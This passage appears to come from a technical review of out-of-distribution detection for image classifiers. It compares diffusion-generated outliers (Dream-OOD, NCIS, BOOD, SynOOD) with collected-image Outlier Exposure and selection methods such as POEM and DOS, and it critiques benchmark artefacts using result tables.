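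The paper gives the Gaussian noise a puzzlingly large variance of 0.02 to 0.2 per coordinate. In 768 dimensions, even a variance of 0.02 produces noise with a typical length of √(768 × 0.02) ≈ 3.9, almost four times the length of the embedding it is added to. The noisy embedding would point about 76 degrees away from the original and should have little to do with the class. If the figures are standard deviations instead, the angle is about 29 degrees at 0.02 and 80 degrees at 0.2. That fits the published pictures better, since jellyfish and ladybirds gradually turn into other things as the noise increases.

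On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 87% of the improvement came from training on diffusion images with roughly the right amount of noise, and the rest came from careful placement. The energy score had an FPR95 of 80.2% without training outliers. Adding plain noise to the class-name embeddings, with no search for the edge of the data, lowered it to 45.3%, and the full method lowered it to 40.3%.

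Where the outliers lie still matters to some extent. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, Du and colleagues also tried outliers generated from the names of the other 900 classes. These were good pictures of unfamiliar objects, but training with them gave an AUROC of 87.8%, lower than the 89.5% from the energy score without outliers. Dream-OOD's images gave 92.0%.

### NCIS and the shape of a class

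Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticize Dream-OOD for finding the edge of the data in one space and generating images from another. Its encoder is separate from Stable Diffusion, so an embedding at the edge of the encoder's data may still make Stable Diffusion generate an ordinary leopard. Their method, NCIS, gets the embeddings from Stable Diffusion itself. For each training image, it starts from the class name's embedding and adjusts it for three steps to reduce the error in predicting noise added to that image. Computing these embeddings for CIFAR-100 took about 13 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

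NCIS then uses an invertible network to learn the shape that each class forms among these embeddings. Training pushes one group of the network's outputs, called invariants, towards zero for every member of the class, and leaves the other outputs free to vary. The network can't achieve this by shrinking everything to a point, because its design preserves volume, so squeezing some directions stretches others.

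The points on the bent sheet from the section on the variational autoencoder have the form (z₁, z₂, z₁²/2). Subtracting z₁²/2 from the third coordinate flattens the sheet, and adding it back restores the bend. For example, flattening moves (0.75, 0.5, 0.28) to (0.75, 0.5, 0). The third coordinate is now an invariant because it is 0 for every point on the sheet. NCIS builds its network from many steps of this kind, with a learned function of the class and the other coordinates in place of z₁²/2.

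NCIS fits one Gaussian per class in the flattened space, draws an unlikely point, maps it back through the network and generates an image from the result. Changing the invariants moves the embedding off the class's manifold, while changing the free coordinates moves it along the manifold. For example, (0.75, 0.5, 0.4) maps back to (0.75, 0.5, 0.68), above the sheet, while (3, 0.5, 0) maps back to (3, 0.5, 4.5), still on the sheet but far up its side. The images include a leopard-print boot for the leopard class and a green clay hamster.

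### BOOD and the class decision boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep Dream-OOD's encoder but use the class decision boundary to place their outliers. They call a training feature close to the boundary if a few small changes are enough to alter its predicted class. Each change adds or subtracts 0.015 from every coordinate, with the signs that most increase the classification loss:

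z ← z + 0.015 · sign(gradient of the loss).

BOOD counts the steps each feature needs to cross the boundary, keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest, and pushes these across the boundary and two steps further. It then generates images from them as Dream-OOD does. In 768 dimensions, one step has a length of 0.42, so if the features have length 1, as in the encoder's training loss, the two extra steps carry them well past the boundary.

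The table compares the three methods with earlier ones, using the average over five sets of test outliers for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100. All figures are percentages. NPOS is the version of feature-space synthesis without the Gaussian assumption.

| Method | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 76.5 | 48.1 | 90.0 |
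| Energy | 80.2 | 77.1 | 48.7 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 74.3 | 79.5 | 41.4 | 91.2 |
| Boundary GAN | 87.4 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 67.0 |
| VOS | 74.0 | 79.5 | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| NPOS | 46.7 | 85.9 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 92.0 |
| NCIS | 10.8 | 97.5 | 33.9 | 93.3 |
| BOOD | 10.7 | 97.4 | 35.4 | 92.4 |

The three diffusion methods hardly changed classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it was 79.0% without outliers and between 78.0% and 78.9% with these methods, whereas the boundary GAN lowered it to 70.1%.

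NCIS and BOOD cut Dream-OOD's error on CIFAR-100 by almost three quarters, but improved on it by only 3 to 5 points on ImageNet-100. The three diffusion methods accepted 45% to 54% of the texture images in the ImageNet-100 test, while the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 13%. This may be because images generated from object names don't cover plain textures. The energy score may contribute just as much, since it accepted 64% of the textures when no outliers were used in training.

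### Resizing and the CIFAR-100 results

Part of the large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from how the outlier images are resized, not from where the outliers lie. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion's are much larger, so the generated images must be shrunk. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some of the original pixels and discards the rest, which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which leaves smoother edges. If every training outlier has the same kind of edge, the classifier can separate outliers from real images by their edges alone.

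Doorenbos and colleagues tested this by changing one component at a time, with 6,400 outliers:

| Resizing | Model of the data | Embeddings | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | As in NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | As in NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Linear | Dream-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Linear | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Invertible network | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Random mixture of both | Invertible network | NCIS | 12.8 |

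The two changes in resizing account for 21.1 of the 36 points, the new embeddings for 9.3, and the invertible network for 1.6. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that outlier detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to what an image shows.

Results on the individual test sets support the same conclusion. Places365, LSUN and iSUN are all mostly photographs of scenes, so a detector that relied on image content should do about equally well on them. The table gives the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

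| Method | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 70.9 | 24.3 | 1.1 |
| NCIS | 8.7 | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| BOOD | 40.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Dream-OOD accepts 71% of one collection of scenes and 1% of another. NCIS does better on Places365 than on LSUN, while BOOD does better on LSUN. Differences in how the collections were cropped, resized and compressed explain these results more easily than differences in their subjects. The CIFAR-100 averages are therefore an unreliable measure of how well each method covers the in-distribution boundary.

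### Class boundary samples as stand-ins for the edge of the data

BOOD assumes that outliers near the class decision boundary also show a classifier where its data end. This is only partly true for the discs of cats and dogs in the first section. The cats lie in a disc of radius 1 around (−2, 0) and the dogs in one around (2, 0), so the class boundary is the line x = 0. BOOD would push the cat closest to the line, at (−1, 0), to the right until it crosses the line and ends up in the gap between the discs. That point is a good outlier, but the method never produces one at (−3.2, 0), just past the far side of the cats.

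The CIFAR-100 classifiers get about a fifth of test images wrong, so their class boundaries often run through the data. Where classes overlap, even a feature pushed just over a boundary may produce an ordinary picture of a familiar class, which is then labeled an outlier.

Measurements of real outliers give the assumption some support. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured how far features lie from class boundaries. In feature space, the surface where the predicted class i and another class j have equal scores is flat, and the distance to it is

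|(wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + bᵢ − bⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where w and b are the weights and constants of the last layer. This is a lower limit on the distance to the region of class j, and it is exact for the nearest class. Averaged over all the other classes, it tends to be larger for in-distribution inputs than for outliers. It also grows with distance from the mean of the training features, so some outliers lie as far from the class boundaries as in-distribution inputs do. Liu and Qin therefore divide it by the distance from the mean. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for an ImageNet classifier, with low values counting as signs of an outlier.

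| Test outliers | Distance to class boundaries | Distance from the mean | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 90.5 | 47.8 | 93.7 |
| SUN (scenes) | 85.6 | 58.6 | 87.0 |
| Places (scenes) | 83.1 | 59.0 | 84.3 |
| Textures | 86.8 | 41.9 | 92.1 |

In 83% to 91% of random pairs, the outlier is closer to the class boundaries than the in-distribution image is. The second column shows that real outliers in these tests are about as far from the mean as the training data are, so few of them can be far beyond a class. This helps explain why the pattern doesn't fail more often. Training on samples near class boundaries suits such tests, but it doesn't teach the classifier where each class ends on the side away from the boundaries.

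Liu and Qin's theoretical model places the class means evenly around a common centre, and all the class boundaries pass through that centre. As a feature moves straight outward from the centre, its distance to every class boundary grows in proportion, so by that measure it looks more and more familiar. Dividing by the distance from the mean keeps the score constant, so a point a thousand times farther out than a class member, in the same direction, gets the same score.

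Angles have the same limitation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024) measure the angle, seen from the mean, between a feature and its projection onto a class boundary. They find that this angle is larger for in-distribution inputs, and argue that Liu and Qin's division adds a factor that doesn't help to separate them from out-of-distribution inputs. But if the boundary passes through the mean, Liu and Qin's ratio is the sine of this angle, and neither measure changes as a feature moves directly away from the mean.

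BOOD's push hardly reaches a second part of the in-distribution boundary. For a classifier that compares features with 100 class embeddings, the gradient is a combination of those embeddings and the feature itself, so it has no component in at least 667 of the 768 dimensions. Keeping only the gradient's signs also moves the feature in the remaining dimensions, which typically account for about a third of the step's squared length, but this is a side effect that was not designed to cover them.

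Liao and colleagues tried several alternatives on CIFAR-100, and the results cast doubt on whether crossing the class boundary is what makes BOOD work:

| How the outlier features were made | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Selected features near the class boundary, unchanged | 99.6 |
| Random training features, pushed across | 44.3 |
| Features moved away from their class centres | 40.5 |
| Features with Gaussian noise added | 19.0 |
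| Selected features, pushed across (BOOD) | 10.7 |

Plain noise, which ignores class boundaries, achieves most of the improvement from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to BOOD's 10.7%. It also does much better than pushing random features across a class boundary. NCIS matches BOOD's result without using class boundaries. Moving features away from their class centres, which should produce some outliers on the far sides, did badly. But the comparison doesn't hold distance from the data fixed, so those outliers may have been too close or too far.

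### How close, and how many

NCIS provides the most direct evidence on distance. It adds an adjustable constant, λ, to the variance of every coordinate in the flattened space. λ is tiny compared with the variance of the free coordinates but large compared with that of the invariants, so raising it mainly moves outliers off the class's manifold. Their typical distance from the manifold is proportional to √λ, so cutting λ by a factor of ten brings them about 3.2 times closer.

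Using 3,200 outliers on CIFAR-100, Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection generally improved as λ fell to about 10⁻⁶, then got worse, probably because some of the generated images were now ordinary members of the class mislabelled as outliers. The other two methods also work best at a moderate distance. Dream-OOD did worse when its noise setting rose to 0.2. For BOOD, Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps past the class boundary and got the best results with two.

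When an outlier is far from the data, any boundary in the wide strip between them fits the training set. Moving the outlier closer narrows the strip. Coverage should count only outliers within a fairly narrow range of distances, because those farther away hardly constrain the boundary and those closer do harm. λ mainly controls distance off the class manifold, so the experiment doesn't establish the best distance for outliers along the manifold.

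Doorenbos and colleagues also varied the number of outliers, N, and found that the error falls along a power law, FPR95 ≈ c · N^(−b). Two results in the paper allow a rough estimate of b. The FPR95 was 12.8% with 6,400 outliers and 10.8% in the main experiment. If the main experiment used 100,000 outliers, as Dream-OOD's did, b is about 0.06. Each doubling of N would then cut the error by about 4% of its value, and halving the error would take roughly 100,000 times as many outliers.

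We would expect slow, steady improvement if the outliers were gradually filling in a boundary with many dimensions. When N points spread evenly over m dimensions, the gaps between them shrink in proportion to N^(−1/m). If the error were proportional to the size of the gaps, an exponent of 0.06 would mean about 17 dimensions, far fewer than the 776 normal directions of a digit. Thousands of outliers would then make visible progress but still be far from covering the boundary completely. This estimate rests on two data points and a guess about how error relates to gap size, and error often follows a power law as any kind of training data grows. Extra images could also help by making it harder for the classifier to rely on quirks of the generated ones.

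Using more outliers made no clear difference in Karzanov and Detyniecki's feature-space experiments, possibly because there are so many low-variance directions. Outliers made with diffusion models, by contrast, stay among natural images.

Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, report good results from very few outliers. They train on Stable Diffusion's compressed representation of an image without decoding it into pixels, and they add two training losses, so the number of outliers isn't directly comparable with that of other methods. The benefit was small on near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as test outliers, the AUROC was 79.3%, compared with 78.4% for the energy score without training on outliers. BOOD, when trained on ImageNet-100, still accepted 54% and 75% of the images in two near-outlier collections, only 2 or 3 percentage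 points fewer than Dream-OOD.

### Near-boundary images for vision-language models

Some newer detectors start from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in one shared space. NegLabel, a 2024 method, compares an image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 "negative labels", words for other things. The score is

sim(x, known) / (sim(x, known) + sim(x, negative)),

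where sim is the total similarity to each list. This fails mostly on outliers that look much like the training images, because CLIP places them close to the known names.

In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generate outlier images to fine-tune CLIP. Their method, SynOOD, uses a multimodal language model to list what a training picture contains besides its subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, leaves, tourists and a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the picture with that list as its prompt, which keeps the setting but replaces the panda. SynOOD makes three attempts. After each one, an ordinary classifier computes the energy of the new image, and the gradient of that energy is used to adjust the starting noise for the next.

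The loss as printed may have the wrong sign. It equals a constant plus the energy, so reducing it makes the image score as more in-distribution under the classifier. The prompt would then move the image away from the panda while the gradient moved it back. That could still produce images near the boundary, but it doesn't match the description, in which the gradient helps replace the subject.

SynOOD matches each generated image with a negative label, then trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image network and adjusts about half of the negative labels' embeddings. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes, its average FPR95 over four test sets was 14.3%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel. Training instead on images generated directly from the negative labels, which are typically farther from the training data, lowered it only to 21.9%. Because the rest of the training was the same,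 this is good evidence that outliers close to the training images are more useful than distant ones.

The gain is uneven, though. On Places the error fell from 35.6% to 12.1%, while on SUN, another collection of scenes, it stayed at 20.5%. On OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near from far outliers, SynOOD lowered the FPR95 from 74.7% to 71.7% on near outliers and from 25.7% to 17.1% on far ones. Its images were designed to sit at the edge of the data, where near outliers are supposed to lie, but they helped less with near outliers than with far ones.

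SynOOD's performance improved with more images up to about 50,000, then declined slightly. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to adjusting too many of the negative labels, which makes easy outliers harder to detect. If they are right, we can infer little about coverage from the decline.

### What Stable Diffusion's training data contribute

Dream-OOD requires the user to supply only the in-distribution data and the class names, but it makes its outliers with Stable Diffusion, which its developers trained on 5 billion captioned web images from LAION-5B. These must include many scenes, plants and textures of the kinds found in the test sets. VOS and NPOS had no such source, so comparing them with diffusion methods tests the effect of the extra data as well as the way of placing outliers.

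The extra data also change how the formal limits on outlier detection apply. Fang and colleagues proved their impossibility results for a learner that has only in-distribution data, whereas Stable Diffusion adds information about which images people put on the web. That information is useful as long as the outliers in deployment are similar images.

None of the three main papers reports repeating the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on the classifier's own images, which would separate the two contributions. The benefit should shrink in fields that web images represent poorly. Doorenbos and colleagues say Stable Diffusion can't generate realistic outliers for medical images, and Liao and colleagues expect BOOD to perform worse on data far from the diffusion model's training set. In Karzanov and Detyniecki's 2026 comparison, which included retinal photographs and industrial parts,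 training with their feature-space outliers gave a higher average AUROC than either NCIS or Dream-OOD, without needing a diffusion model.

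## Training on collected outlier images instead of generated ones

All the methods so far generate outliers, on the theory that the most useful ones lie close to the training data. A simpler approach is to train on a large collection of downloaded photographs. Most of these are far from the in-distribution boundary, so if they work just as well, a classifier may not need outliers that lie close to it.

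Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call this approach Outlier Exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They fine-tune a trained classifier for ten more passes, using the confidence loss on the outliers with a weight of 0.5. They chose this weight without using any test outliers. For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. For TinyImageNet, the outliers come from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the 1,000 classes of the standard version.

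The table gives the AUROC in per cent before and after fine-tuning, with the top softmax probability as the score.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier | TinyImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 89.1 → 97.6 | 70.7 → 83.4 | 74.2 → 99.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.8 → 98.4 | 71.4 → 86.9 | 80.8 → 99.8 |
| Textures | 88.4 → 97.7 | 73.8 → 84.8 | 70.4 → 98.5 |
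| Unseen classes from a sister dataset | 87.9 → 93.3 | 75.4 → 75.7 | 72.8 → 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.7 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 95.7 | 33.7 → 76.5 |
| Two-level noise (each value −1 or 1) | 79.9 → 99.8 | 79.4 → 93.0 | 62.0 → 65.1 |
| Average of all eight test sets | 89.3 → 97.8 | 73.1 → 87.9 | 64.9 → 92.2 |

These are large gains, and the test outliers didn't have to resemble the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with web photographs as outliers improved from 96.4% to 99.8% on icons and emojis. The method also works on text. With sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, the AUROC of a classifier of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%. The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training from scratch with the outliers lowered it to 4.26%.

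Training on collected images helps little with near outliers. The CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and a scene classifier improved only from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 unseen kinds of scene. The TinyImageNet classifier is an exception, but its training and test outliers both came from ImageNet.

### Noise and GAN images as substitutes

Hendrycks and colleagues also used training images with added noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. The Waterloo method's speckled digits might have the same weakness. But Hendrycks and colleagues report no noise levels or scores for this experiment, so it is weak evidence against off-manifold outliers in general.

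The boundary GAN improved outlier detection only slightly when Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings for every test set, without tuning on test outliers as Lee and colleagues had. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUROC of 88.1% with ordinary training, 89.6% with the GAN, and 97.2% when the GAN-trained network was then fine-tuned on collected images. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

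The photographs seem to help in large part because they are varied. CIFAR-10 images are about as close to CIFAR-100 as outliers can be, yet training on them as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. There were 50,000 of these images, but they came from only ten classes. Cutting the web collection to the same size made almost no difference. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, its average area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. More classes also meant more images here, so this experiment separates the effect of variety from that of quantity less cleanly than the first.

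### Choosing the images nearest the boundary

If most collected images are far from the boundary, training might do better with the few that are close. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, built a method to find them. At the start of each pass, it scores 400,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs and keeps 50,000 as training outliers. The score is

G(x) = −|w · φ(x)|,

where φ(x) is the image's feature vector and w is a list of weights. The product w · φ(x) estimates how outlier-like the image is. At 3, the image has a 95% chance of being an outlier, and at 0 the chance is even. An image at 0.2 therefore ranks far above one at 3.

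The weights w come from a regression that separates recent training images from recent outliers. The regression gives a probability distribution over w instead of a single estimate, and the method draws a new w from it for each pass. The random draw makes the method try images whose position is still uncertain, whereas a greedy method would keep choosing the images that its current estimate puts nearest the boundary.

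On CIFAR-100, the energy score's average FPR95 over six sets of test outliers was 65.9% without training on outliers, 19.3% with randomly chosen training outliers, and 15.1% with training outliers selected by POEM. Training on random outliers therefore accounted for over 90% of the improvement, and POEM's selection accounted for the rest. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered the FPR95 only to 19.2%. POEM also did better than NTOM, an earlier greedy method with an FPR95 of 20.0%, but part of that lead comes from a different loss. When POEM used NTOM's reject class instead of the energy loss, its FPR95 was 17.1%.

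POEM's advantage over random selection also depends on having a large pool to choose from. On CIFAR-10, halving the pool raised POEM's FPR95 from 2.5% to 4.2%, close to the 4.6% for random selection, although Ming and colleagues call POEM insensitive to pool size.

They also offer a theorem to support selecting outliers near the boundary. It models familiar images and outliers as two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, and builds a linear classifier by subtracting the average outlier from the average familiar image. The guarantee on the error rate improves as the chosen outliers get closer to the boundary. But the theorem doesn't compare them with random outliers, which do better in this model. Random outliers average about −μ, so the difference of the averages is about 2μ plus noise. Outliers on the boundary average about zero along μ, so the difference is only about μ, with the same noise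 in the other directions. The model also fixes the boundary to pass through the origin, so the classifier doesn't have to learn the boundary's location, which nearby outliers are supposed to teach.

### Spreading the selection

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, argue that picking the closest outliers produces too many of the same kind. They sorted a pool of web images into six clusters and found that greedy selection took nearly twice as many images from one cluster as from another. Their method, diverse outlier sampling, selects outliers at each training step as follows:

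1. Take a group of candidate outliers and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. Sort them into as many clusters as there are outliers to select (64).
3. From each cluster, take the image that the classifier is least inclined to put in the reject class.

The method therefore selects outliers that are both varied and close. The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, for CIFAR-100 classifiers. The web pool is a cleaned set of 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

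| Selection | Training target | Web pool | ImageNet pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reject class | 39.9 | 7.6 |
| Closest (NTOM) | Reject class | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| Closest in each cluster (DOS) | Reject class | 24.4 | 3.2 |
| Random | Energy | 37.7 | 9.4 |
| Closest, with random draws (POEM) | Energy | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| Closest in each cluster (DOS) | Energy | 29.4 | not reported |

Closeness alone doesn't explain the gains. With the reject class, choosing the closest images worked worse than choosing random ones, whichever pool they came from. POEM did better than random selection on the ImageNet pool but much worse on the web pool, where its classification accuracy also fell to 63.4%, from 75.6% without outliers. Some of the web images it chose may have been so close to the training classes that they acted as mislabelled examples.

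Diversity explains more, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the table has no method that takes a random image from each cluster. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues found that outliers spread evenly over six clusters worked much better than the same number from one cluster. That comparison is extreme, since random selection would rarely take every outlier from one cluster.

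The size of the gain from DOS is also uncertain. On the web pool, DOS cut the average error by 15.5 percentage points compared with random selection using the same loss. Two of the six test sets, resized LSUN and iSUN, account for two thirds of that reduction. The resized LSUN images contain obvious artefacts, so a detector can score well on them without recognising what they show. On Places365, the error rose from 54.9% to 59.6%.

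The choice of image pool matters more than the method of selecting images from it. Ordinary Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 47.1% with the web pool and 10.0% with the ImageNet pool. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the web pool's small size, but that is doubtful if 50,000 images work nearly as well as the full collection. The ImageNet photographs may resemble the test outliers more closely, either in subject or in how they were shrunk.

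All six test sets contain far outliers, so neither POEM nor DOS was tested where closeness should help most. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest anomalies and got slightly worse on noise. This suggests that closeness and diversity may help with different test outliers.

### Collected, generated and no outliers under one protocol

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained about 40 detectors under the same rules and reported results for near and far outliers separately. The training and test outliers shared no classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a selection of 200 ImageNet classes.

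| Training data | Test outliers | Softmax, no outliers | Energy, no outliers | VOS (generated) | Outlier Exposure (collected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.0 |

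VOS was barely better than plain energy except on far outliers for CIFAR-100. Collected images gave clearly better results on near outliers for both CIFAR datasets. This is surprising because nobody chose those images to be near the training data, and generated outliers are supposed to have the advantage on near outliers. NPOS, the other method that generates outliers, scored 94.5% on far outliers for ImageNet-200, well above Outlier Exposure, but only 79.4% on near ones, below both detectors that used no outliers.

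The near results for CIFAR probably overstate how much the collected images help. The training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the two near test sets, TinyImageNet, contains other ImageNet classes. The other near test set for CIFAR-100 is CIFAR-10, on which the original Outlier Exposure experiment found almost no gain. If that was also true here, the 8-point rise in the average came almost entirely from a 16-point rise on TinyImageNet. The classifier could have learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs in general. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises the same objection, that a detector trained on outliers from another dataset tends to overfit to the difference between the datasets.

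For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the remaining 800 ImageNet classes. They come from the same source as the familiar images, so the classifier can't use this shortcut. The gain over softmax shrinks to 1.5 points on near outliers, and the result on far outliers is 1.1 points worse than softmax's. A nearest-neighbour detector trained without outliers reached 93.2% on the far ones. In a similar test with 100 ImageNet classes as training data and 800 others as outliers, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 69.2% for Outlier Exposure, but doesn't compare it with a classifier trained without outliers.

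The OpenOOD table includes no method that generates outlier images with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-100, NCIS and BOOD had an average FPR95 of about 11%, close to the 10.0% for random ImageNet photographs in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but the test sets differ. Comparisons on OpenOOD's own test sets aren't always fair either. Li and colleagues trained SynOOD on 50,000 ImageNet images, but compared it with OpenOOD detectors trained on over 1.2 million. The extra images probably helped those detectors on near outliers.

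### How the test set decides the verdict

Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 95% on photographs and 70% on noise, and another has 75% on photographs and 100% on noise. Which one has the higher average depends on how many of the test sets are noise. If all eight sets are photographs, the first detector's average is 20 points higher. If three of the eight are noise, the averages are nearly equal, at 85.6% and 84.4%. If five are noise, the second detector's average is about 11 points higher.

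Apart from MNIST digits, OpenOOD's test outliers are all photographs of objects, scenes, textures, plants and house numbers. It therefore can't reveal whether a classifier fails to detect off-manifold outliers, and neither can the benchmarks for the diffusion methods.

Training on collected outliers can leave a gap. After Outlier Exposure, the TinyImageNet classifier had an AUROC of 99.8% on Places365 but 65.1% on two-level noise. The score was part of the problem. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the top probability with a measure of how far all the class probabilities are from equal, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. But a model that estimates how probable an image is, without using class probabilities, had a similar gap after training with collected outliers, with an AUROC of 90.9% on LSUN scenes and 56.5% on two-level noise. There may also be a gap for digits.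 *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that Outlier Exposure with OpenOOD's training outliers helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most test sets but not on MNIST.

Noise tests can also overstate how well a method detects outliers. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, Outlier Exposure added 22 points on average on the three computer-generated test sets but only 10 on the five sets of photographs. Vernekar and colleagues' method also did far better on noise than on unseen digits. Pure noise is easy to recognise from pixel statistics alone, so success on it is weak evidence that a classifier has a tight boundary around its data.

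It is debatable whether a slightly off-manifold image should count as an outlier. OpenOOD has a second kind of test, full-spectrum detection, which counts corrupted images of the known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog, as in-distribution. Under this rule, Vernekar and colleagues' speckled digits would be in-distribution, and a classifier that rejected them would score lower. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that training on collected outliers lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted versions of the familiar images, a drop that the usual tests on clean images don't measure.

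### Overlap, and fields without a collection

The main argument for generating outliers is that a collection may already contain the kinds of images used as test outliers. In the original experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but a web collection that large surely includes many bedrooms, streets and other scenes like those in the test sets Places365 and LSUN. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes also appeared in both the training and the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues say this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

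Overlap can't explain all of the benefit, though. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's code repository for Outlier Exposure includes the cleaned set of 300,000 images that Jiang and colleagues used, with the CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes removed. With this set, Outlier Exposure still cut the FPR95 on Places365 from 83.0% to 54.7% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The FPR95 was much lower, 30.9%, with the ImageNet pool, which did not go through this cleaning.

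A collection of images that doesn't overlap with the test outliers may also be impossible to find. Zhang and colleagues provide no training outliers for the full ImageNet because, with 1,000 varied classes already in the training data, such images are hard to find. Wang and colleagues write that even a carefully chosen collection may not capture the fine distinctions needed to detect near outliers. For example, a classifier of bird species would learn little from a million photographs of furniture and streets about how the species it knows differ from unseen ones.

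Other fields lack large public collections of outliers, such as unrelated retinal photographs or images of defective machine parts. Ordinary web photographs differ so much from these fields' images that a classifier can tell them apart by trivial cues. Hendrycks and colleagues met a mild form of this problem with text, where detection improved significantly once they processed the outliers to look more like the training data. Ming and colleagues say that synthetic outliers may be the better choice when the available ones are few or very different from the training data. Stable Diffusion also depends on web photographs, so the remaining options are methods that build outliers from the training data alone, such as VOS, GCOS and the Waterloo autoencoder.
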